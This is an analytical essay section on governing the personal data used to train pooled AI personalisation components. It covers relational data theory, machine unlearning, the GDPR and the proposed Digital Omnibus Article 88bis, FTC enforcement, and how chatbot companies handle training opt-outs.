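*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relation between that person and everyone who shares a relevant feature with them. The company wants the horizontal relations because they allow it to make predictions about other people. Viljoen therefore thinks it misses the purpose of collecting data to treat the effects on those people as side effects of a private exchange, like pollution that a factory would get rid of if it could.

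In her main example, Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains a recognition system on the photographs, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share his data and approves of how the police used it, so giving him stronger rights over it would not help Ben.

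Work on group privacy considers whether a group can have a privacy interest of its own. *Group Privacy*, a 2017 collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, deals with groups that exist only because an algorithm sorted people together. In PROPER, a router creates such groups by assigning each user a mixture of adapters. The members have no name for their group and no way to find one another, so they can't easily object together to how a company profiles them, as a religious community can. Differential privacy doesn't protect these groups, because it limits any one person's influence but still lets the company learn what members have in common.

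Viljoen proposes democratic control over what data an organisation collects and why. She imagines a town threatened by drought, where the water authority wants to record each household's water use. One resident, Cate, objects because she fears the authority will use the data against people like her. Her refusal would not prevent this, since the authority can learn about households like hers from similar ones nearby. But if many people refused, the authority could not plan fairly, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that even compulsory collection can be legitimate if everyone affected has a real say in its purposes and conditions. A private company that collected the same data with everyone's individual consent would not meet this standard.

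The case for compulsory collection is weaker for chatbots than for water. People need water, while a pooled adapter often improves accuracy by a point or two. A town's residents can also vote, whereas a chatbot's users live in many countries, and the chatbot may draw inferences about people who don't use it. Viljoen recognises that how to choose the relevant public is one of the main questions for democratic data governance.

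There are more modest options, such as a cooperative that negotiates what a company may train on its members' data. For its members, this would address the coordination problem in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, but the cooperative would not represent non-members like Ben. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent but object to making it the only safeguard. They point to medical research, where a review board must approve a study before researchers ask patients to sign consent forms. For pooled personalisation, an independent board could decide which traits a shared component may learn and whom the company may apply them to. Contributors would then choose whether to take part.

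### What refusals cost other people

The case for pooling data depends on who benefits. Heavy users supply most of the data but gain least, so if they all refused, mainly newcomers would lose out. A person who refuses pooled training but uses a shared component benefits from other people's data without contributing their own.

If people refuse at random, a large pool loses little accuracy. If half of the 1,000 contributors in the one-trait example refused, the expected squared error in the population mean would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0006, which is still far too small to matter. A hypernetwork or a language model would lose more because it has much more to learn than one mean.

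Refusals do more harm when they depend on users' tastes. Suppose 20% of users differ from the rest by 0.5 on average, and all of them refuse. The estimated mean is then off by 0.1, which adds a squared error of 0.01, about thirty times the error from having only 1,000 contributors. Adding more contributors from the other 80% does not correct this. The shared component is also least accurate for the users who refused.

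Small minorities face the hardest choice because they can gain a great deal by pooling their data with one another, but unusual data makes contributors easier to detect. A company can make this choice easier by limiting how much data it takes from each person, keeping sensitive topics out of the pool and offering minorities the shared component whether or not they contribute. It cannot fairly tell everyone that one person's refusal makes the service noticeably worse.

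### Withdrawing from a pool

If Ana withdraws her permission for personal use, the company can delete her private adapter, user embedding and history, along with any backups, without changing anyone else's model.

A user's influence on a shared component is spread over all its weights and mixed with everyone else's. Deleting her texts from storage does not change these weights. The only certain way to remove her influence is to retrain the component without her data. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result, or something close to it, with less work.

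*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) develops an exact method for removing a person's data from a trained model. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. With 10,000 contributors in 20 shards, removing one person means retraining one model on the data of the other 499 people in that shard. If 100 people scattered at random withdraw together, nearly every model needs retraining, so the saving disappears. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the users, which brings back some of the data shortage that pooling was meant to relieve.

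Approximate unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead, for example by training the model to give the withdrawn texts lower probability. They are faster, but a model that no longer reproduces someone's texts may still show their influence in other ways. A membership or user inference attack can show that unlearning failed, but a failed attack does not prove that unlearning worked, especially since these attacks miss most contributors even when nothing has been unlearned.

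Plain retraining is realistic for many of the components in this field. Tan and colleagues trained their hypernetwork in seven and a half hours, so a company could retrain one of that size every month, leaving out the data of anyone who had withdrawn since the previous round. Contributors would need to know that their data may continue to influence the model until the next round.

When the shared part of a system is retrained, the parts that depend on it must be updated too. Retraining OPPU's base model would mean retraining every user's private adapter, because each was fitted to the old weights. At about 20 seconds each, a million adapters would take one processor around 230 days. LoRe would only have to refit a few weights for each user. Per-Pcs could delete the adapter pieces that a departing user had shared and choose replacements for the users who had received them, but its base model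 may also have learned from that user's data.

Training with strong user-level differential privacy makes withdrawal less urgent, because the component would have been nearly the same without Ana's data. It still does not honour her request to withdraw. None of these methods prevents inferences about her either, because even a perfect deletion leaves the 200 people with similar recipes in the pool.

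### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. A contract to provide a personalised service may cover using a person's data to personalise their own model. For training on pooled data, the main options are consent and legitimate interest. Consent must be specific and freely given, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A company relying on legitimate interest does not need permission, but it must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the interests of the people concerned, who have a right to object.

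Under purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Answering a user's question and training an adapter for other people are different purposes, so a company cannot assume that permission for one covers the other. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. Under the GDPR's recitals, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different uses where separate consent would be appropriate. A company that relies on consent should therefore ask about personal use and pooled training separately.

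The law partly protects people from inferences made about them. Once the company records that Ana is probably vegetarian, that record is her personal data, even though the company inferred it from a rule learned from other people's data. She can ask to see the record and, if the company relies on legitimate interest, object to the profiling. She has no comparable right over the general rule, because it is not about her. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice also decided that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the stricter protection given to sensitive data.

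The right to have data deleted applies to a trained component only if its weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant.

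A private adapter stored under Ana's account would almost certainly fail this test. A shared LoRA adapter could fail too, because membership inference worked well on adapters trained on a few thousand texts. A reward basis with about 25,000 numbers, trained on many people's data with clipping and noise, is much more likely to pass. If a regulator accepts that the basis is anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the weights themselves, and someone who withdraws consent cannot demand that the company retrain them.

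The opinion also considers development separately from deployment. Development includes every stage before deployment, as the law firm CMS explains in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The distinction roughly matches the one between training a shared component on contributors' data and using it to draw conclusions about Ana. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interest can be the legal basis for either stage, depending on the circumstances, and that a regulator may order a company to delete a model trained unlawfully.

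### The proposed change to the GDPR

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus may settle the legal basis for pooled training in companies' favour. In it, the European Commission proposed a new article on using personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the idea if it came with safeguards, but by April the member states opposed it, according to Agence Europe (2026). The member states later changed their minds, and the Council of the EU, which represents them, announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The text includes the article as Article 88bis.

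The article is not yet law. The Council must negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Shortly before the Council's decision, the groups in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Cornelißen points out that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and that many already rely on legitimate interest, though its use for training is disputed. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

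The privacy organisation noyb reads the article very differently, arguing in *AI* (2026) that it presumes companies' interests to be overriding and would cover people who have never been customers, as well as chats from decades ago. noyb also argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the same duties and the right to object already apply. On the balancing test, Cornelißen's reading fits the GDPR better, because the provision to which the new article refers includes that test. But noyb is right that anyone whose data a company uses on this basis can already object. In practice, much depends on how strictly regulators and courts apply the test once the law names AI as a permitted purpose.

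The change would include Ana's data in pooled training unless she opted out, instead of asking her first. Many people never change a default setting, so pools would be larger and probably more representative. This could help users with little data, but it would also allow more accurate inferences about people who object.

The exception for sensitive data would be narrower, covering only training data that companies had collected incidentally. They would have to delete any sensitive data they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A GPO predictor trained on users' religious or political opinions would not qualify, because its developer collects those opinions on purpose.

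White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. But it would add a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The GDPR might then not apply to a developer who buys preference pairs without names. That would be hard to justify for long conversations, since people's own words can identify them, but easier for a table of ratings.

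### American enforcement and companies' settings

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with training data through its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about its use of facial recognition and had broken its promise to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2024 FTC staff warned that companies might break the law if they quietly changed their terms to allow AI training on data they had already collected.

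This approach makes companies keep their promises about pooled training, but it depends heavily on what they promised. The FTC has less basis to act against a company that openly announces pooled training from the start, and the company may never have promised anything to people like Ana, whose traits it infers from other people's data.

Companies revise their own terms often. In late 2025 the main consumer chatbots had these arrangements:

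| Company | Training on consumer chats | Control over personal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On by default, with an opt-out | Separate memory settings |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Users had to choose, with the switch already set to on | Separate memory settings |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default for adults, with an opt-out | Opting out also stopped Gemini from keeping a lasting chat history |

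Anthropic had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default. When it changed its terms in August 2025, it also extended storage from 30 days to up to five years for people who agreed. All three companies excluded business customers' data from training by default. If a user who had opted out rated a response, OpenAI could still train on that conversation. Pooled reward models are trained on such ratings.

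OpenAI and Anthropic thus had separate settings for personal use and training, while Google partly tied the two together. None of the three companies offered separate settings for different kinds of training. For example, users could not let a company learn a small shared reward basis from their ratings while keeping their conversations out of the general model, although learning the reward basis reveals far less about them. None of the training switches let users refuse inferences about themselves based on other people's data.
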